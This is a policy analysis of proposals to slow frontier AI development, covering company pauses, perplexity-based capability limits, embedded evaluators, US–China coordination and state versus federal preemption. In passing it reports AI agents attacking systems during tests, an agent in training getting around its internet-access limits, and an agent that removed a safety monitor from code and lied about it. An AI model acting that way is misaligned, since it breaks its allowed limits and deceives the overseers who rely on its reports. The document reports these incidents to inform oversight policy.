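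Nobody can halt a model over an attack they haven't noticed, and detection can be slow. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, and some of Anthropic's cases were discovered months after the tests.

The incidents are weaker evidence for halting training. Most happened during tests, so the obvious fix is to isolate the tests better. Mandatory testing could make such accidents more common, because it requires more people to run dangerous models more often. A law that requires tests should therefore also set rules for containing them.

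Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast assumes abilities the July agents didn't have, but officials who waited for proof would get it only when the damage occurred.

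Theft is also possible long before release. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Many of those flaws may have been harmless, but one exploitable flaw is enough for a theft.

The effect on research is harder to see from outside. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the change (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A release gate wouldn't slow this progress, because the company could keep using the model for research throughout the review.

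### Who wants development to slow

In July, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. He proposed three steps:

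1. Each frontier company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

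He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Now that researchers have models worth studying, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but his support was narrower. He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His approach would delay only release. Mark Zuckerberg indicated on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Companies can delay models voluntarily,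 as Meta did, but this doesn't restrain those that refuse to.

In his own essay, *An Alien Mind*, published earlier that month, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety bars. Law or international agreement could set these bars, and independent auditors or government agencies could check compliance before a company scaled up further or released an advanced model, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*, which drew on the BBC.

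In OpenAI's September statement, which also called for shared standards, Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. He also wrote that OpenAI had already required its GPT-6 Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. OpenAI therefore accepts that internal use can need a check, though it runs this one itself.

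Some critics doubted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Nathan Calvin of Encode shared Pachocki's concern about the risks, but told the BBC that OpenAI's warnings could look like self-interested hype unless the company explained what had prompted them.

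Others want to go much further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Sanders and Casar bills would pause development by law. The development licence that Anderljung and colleagues considered would be a milder version of the same idea.

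Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would favour a pause that included every developer, and how he would find out that he was wrong about safety. A pause that included every developer would remove Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons.

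### A waiting period and a capability limit

Amodei's November outline would extend regulation well beyond release. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one, and could block the training or use of a model that lacked them. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan, Anthropic's October draft limited this power to imminent risks, but the November outline does not. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted that the outline proposes no values for the thresholds.

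Amodei would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period itself.

The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on its length. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which is two upgrades at an average of one about every 77 days. If each upgrade counted as significantly more capable, a 60-to-90-day wait would keep a model out of capabilities research for most or all of the time before its successor appeared. A 14-day wait would take up less than a fifth of that time. The exemption for safety work could also weaken the rule, because a tool that finds errors in safety code finds them in other code too.

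Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman's essay on the same idea. Developers would agree not to cross a set level of capability, measured partly by perplexity, until they reached a specific monitoring milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Its logarithm is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each next token.

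The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The last column shows the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token, calculated as *e* to the power of minus the score, on the assumption that the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
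|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Developers already track the measure during training, so a limit based on it could apply before a model is finished. The measure also captures gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred it to computing power for that reason.

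Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and only the second appears to have passed 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. But the companies would also need to use the same text, and a developer that wanted to evade the limit could try to make its model worse at predicting that text without making it less capable.

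The larger weakness is that perplexity measures the first stage of training. Later training and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledged this limitation. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued for capping computing power instead, because a limit on finished models would let companies keep discovering better methods. Those methods could produce a sudden jump in capability once the limit ended or someone stole them. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to such caps. A cap is easier to check, but it would restrict harmless work and need lowering as training became more efficient.

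Altman backed Pachocki's proposal, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it.

### Pauses decided by the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused work without a legal order.

| Pause | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Security after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for some training; the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
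| Anthropic, August | Security and alignment work | Several weeks for higher-risk training environments |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around limits on its internet access | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, November | Higher safety standards, with no incident behind the decision | At least six weeks |

The August pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Anthropic also stopped outside cyber evaluations for a time. OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a pause in other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It said it would resume training when it was confident in its new safeguards. The Associated Press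 linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed government websites, so it is somewhat unclear what triggered the pause.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then. It had previously postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one during testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. But it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the training delay.

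In each case, the company decided when to stop and when it had done enough. It could act quickly because it did not have to prove anything to a court, but outsiders had to take much of its account on trust. Hot Air reprinted a post accusing Anthropic of missing its training schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. There is no evidence for that accusation, but outsiders cannot easily tell a planned delay from a late project.

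Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Neither company had committed to permanent ones when the August pauses began. Anthropic has since started working with them, but Mowshowitz reported that the developers were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without access to the training plans, an evaluator can confirm that a run hasn't started but not that the company had meant to start it.

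A company can also change its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company may let a less careful one take the lead. But the change makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

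The November delay shows that Anthropic will still pause on its own in some circumstances. Amodei's statement that the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely is broader than the February policy, but it gives outsiders no test to apply. He presented the November measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop those too.

### Observing training and agreeing to slow down

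A regulator can easily see a public release, but training takes place on private computers. The largest runs use so many chips for so long that an inspector with access to data centres would probably notice them. Smaller runs and research experiments look much like a company's other work. A waiting period before internal use would be harder still to enforce, because someone would have to check what employees ask a model to do.

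Amodei proposes copying banking, where some government supervisors work inside the banks. Evaluators working inside AI companies would need records that neither employees nor AI agents could alter. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Evaluators would also need access to secure computing clusters like those Anthropic has built to prevent theft. Each person with access adds some risk of a leak, so the government would have to vet the evaluators.

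A voluntary agreement between companies to slow down would carry the same antitrust risk as an unsupervised standards body, and a safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and held that such arguments should be made to Congress.

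Rival developers could probably agree on how to measure perplexity with little legal risk. An agreement to stop training at 0.70 would be much easier to challenge in court, because it would directly limit what each developer could build. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Justice Department can announce that it doesn't plan to challenge an agreement, but this wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. A statute would be a better solution, since companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other.

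### China and international coordination

An American law could stop training in the United States but could do little to stop a Chinese developer. Amodei put the American lead at 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies kept working at the same speed, one six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and the extra year or two he hopes to gain would use up all of it. His plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, or on export controls and protection against theft lengthening the lead.

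The lead may also be smaller than he thinks. Hot Air cited an index on which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra. One index is weak evidence, and a model that matches another on benchmarks may still be less useful for research.

China's public response to the September essay was hostile. A Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The hostility was unsurprising, because Amodei had asked for tighter limits on China's access to chips as well as cooperation with it. But China's own AI safety framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, so the two governments share at least one concern. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has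 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times in July. A forum could help countries agree on tests and definitions, but Tom Wheeler's point about penalties would also apply to it. American leadership could also put off China. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, and released his company's latest model openly, according to TechCentral. In September OpenAI was still promising only to advocate for compatible international standards, and the forum appears to have still been a proposal in early December.

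On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel on 30 November. No agreement to limit training appears to have followed by early December, and the channel doesn't let either country inspect the other's laboratories. It could still be useful if American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's systems during a test, because the United States could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

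## State laws and federal preemption

With no federal frontier AI law and no international limit on training, the most specific binding rules for developers in the United States come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Congress could override these laws, which is called preemption. Federal proposals differ on whether it should, and on how strong a federal law would have to be before it replaces state laws.

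### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it is released, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

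New York's RAISE Act has similar coverage and duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

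Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. Lehane said in July that it complements the other two laws by requiring outside verification of key disclosures. California also passed two laws in 2026 that mainly concern AI assessors and auditors. According to Lehane, SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates registration, independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors. Neither law establishes a review of every new model.

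None of these laws requires official approval before a release, and none gives officials a specific power to halt a model. Anthropic's October letter to Governor Newsom proposed adding such a power, exercised through the courts. The fines are also small for these companies, since a developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 14 minutes. SB 53 may be most useful for making a company's published framework legally binding, although the company writes the framework and can fill it with phrases such as "may consider".

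### A ceiling and a floor

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars them from going further than federal law. If Congress required an independent audit every year, as the July FRONTIER Act would for large developers, a state could require more frequent audits under a floor but not under a ceiling.

| State's own rule | What the developer must do under a federal ceiling | What the developer must do under a federal floor |
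|---|---|---|
| Audit every six months | Audit every year | Audit every six months |
| Audit every two years | Audit every year | Audit every year |
| No audit | Audit every year | Audit every year |

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules and a federal ceiling does not, so the choice between them matters only where a state wants to be stricter. Even one large state can change the national result under a floor, because a developer usually offers the same model everywhere. If California required an audit every six months, that requirement would in effect apply to the whole country. Supporters of a ceiling object that one state would be setting national policy, while supporters of a floor see this as the way better rules spread.

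If federal law sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, it can be hard to tell which rule is stricter. A state might require an audit every six months that covers only cybersecurity, while the federal audit is annual but covers every catastrophic risk. The developer could carry out both, so a court might let both rules stand. The conflict would be harder to resolve if a state required a company to publish a test result that federal law required it to keep secret. The federal law would need to specify how to resolve such conflicts and who decides which rule is more protective.

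### The White House's campaign against state laws

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

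Trump argued that a single national framework would help the country keep pace with China. His adviser David Sacks said the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported opposition from both parties. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

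DeSantis was right about the law. A federal statute can displace a state law, and so can a regulation that Congress has authorised, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that relies on the argument about conflict with federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

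Pressure can still change state laws before a court rules. In May 2026, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version that EPIC said dropped many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, HB 286, a frontier bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required public safety plans and incident reports from large developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia won a state Senate seat this year and plans to reintroduce it.

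### The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have barred states from regulating how AI models are built. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and the federal audit and disclosure rules would have expired at the same time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would also have displaced a California law on publishing summaries of training data.

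The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Section 9 of the U.S. House text would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for the AI their own agencies buy. The training-data law would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

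California could argue that SB 53 was already in force and so imposes nothing "new". But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" the barred rules, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets.

Some state powers might survive preemption by accident. The preemption clause protects only developers, while AB 1405 regulates auditors. SB 53's whistleblower protections also fall outside the three areas the clause covers. Section 9 would bar states from requiring approval before a release, but it might not bar a law that let officials ask a court to block a dangerous model. The clause making the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way to halt a release binds federal officials, not states, though a developer could still argue that a state halt conflicted with the federal scheme.

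A more serious problem is that states could lose the power to enforce their own framework and audit rules months before the federal ones applied. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks and hire their first auditors. This is a version of Khan's worry that Congress would displace state laws before federal rules worked. Section 9 also doesn't make preemption conditional on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, for instance on free-speech grounds, the ban on state disclosure rules might remain. Congress could fix both problems by preempting state rules only while the matching federal duty is in force.

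Trahan's revision changes the clause more fundamentally, into what she calls "floor preemption" in her summary of 19 November. State laws more protective than the bill would survive, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and weaker ones would be preempted. For example, the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would replace SB 53's usual 15 days, but a state could still require audits twice a year.

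| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Stricter state rules on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Rules on how models are built, for three years | Barred |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Barred |
| Trahan's November revision | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Allowed |
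| Anthropic's June framework | Only the frontier functions that a strong federal law expressly takes over | Barred within those functions |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from Congress

Under OpenAI's approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", states pass matching laws that together form an unofficial national standard, and Congress eventually turns that standard into federal law. In July Lehane listed the common elements as published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that additional provisions would create a patchwork of state laws, and wanted states to stay out of national security decisions and highly technical reviews.

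In September, Lehane put more weight on progress. He wrote that until Congress acts, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", and that harmonising their laws should not freeze requirements in place. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 even though it would prefer Congress to require technical assessments. The approach can produce uniform rules without taking any power from the states, but only while states choose to copy each other. It also leaves open whether OpenAI would want Congress to codify the common elements as a floor, which would let Illinois add to them, or as a ceiling, which would prevent it from doing so.

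Anthropic argued in its June framework that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" that the framework proposes. Even then, it said, preemption should cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

Anthropic's own October draft seems inconsistent with that condition. It would have overridden state law but allowed a halt only for an imminent danger, a limit the framework didn't have. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the preemption clause. The July FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting the condition because it limits preemption to functions that it also regulates. It still falls short of the framework on at least one point, since its halt power also requires an imminent risk.

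### One national regime or fifty

A single national regime makes the most sense for testing. Finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes scarce experts and sometimes classified information, which the federal government has and states mostly lack. If several states demanded the same evidence, more offices would hold details of a model's weaknesses, and any of them could leak those details. California's rules may also shape the models that people in Ohio use, even though those people can't vote in California.

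The cost argument for preemption is weaker for frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said on 1 December that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast noted. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so three frontier safety laws could account for only a small part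 of the savings.

Opponents fear that Congress would replace the only binding rules with something weaker. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. Fiefia said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July clause covers less but never expires, and Congress might take years to correct it. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, each passed a frontier law within about a year, and Illinois added audits to what the others had done.

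A good federal law could also go unenforced. The July bill gives most of its powers to the Commerce Department, part of an administration that has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law. But a lenient federal case could block a tougher state one, because states couldn't start a case against a developer while the US attorney general was suing it over the same violation, and a later federal suit would pause an existing state case.

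Alan Butler, EPIC's director, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave the rest to ordinary conflict preemption, which displaces a state rule that clashes with federal law. That seems the better starting point for disclosure and incident reports. Because the three state laws are similar, a federal minimum that lets states go further would add little work for developers, and it would protect the public if the federal rules turned out to be weak. This approach would be harder to justify if 20 states wrote incompatible audit rules. For classified or highly technical testing, Congress has good reason to make the federal government solely responsible.

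### After the November 2026 elections

The midterm elections made Congress less likely to bar states from passing AI laws stricter than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers, and the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author is now rewriting it to protect stricter state laws. But Trump can veto a bill that sets only minimum standards, and his administration has opposed state rules for a year. The most likely result in the short term may be no preemption statute, which would leave the state laws in force.

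The elections also gave Democrats more power to write and enforce such laws. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters. Many candidates had campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, so this doesn't show support for any particular safety rule.

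Saxena reported that in September Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican author, hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. By 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, which would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

Any bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect two days earlier, on 1 January.
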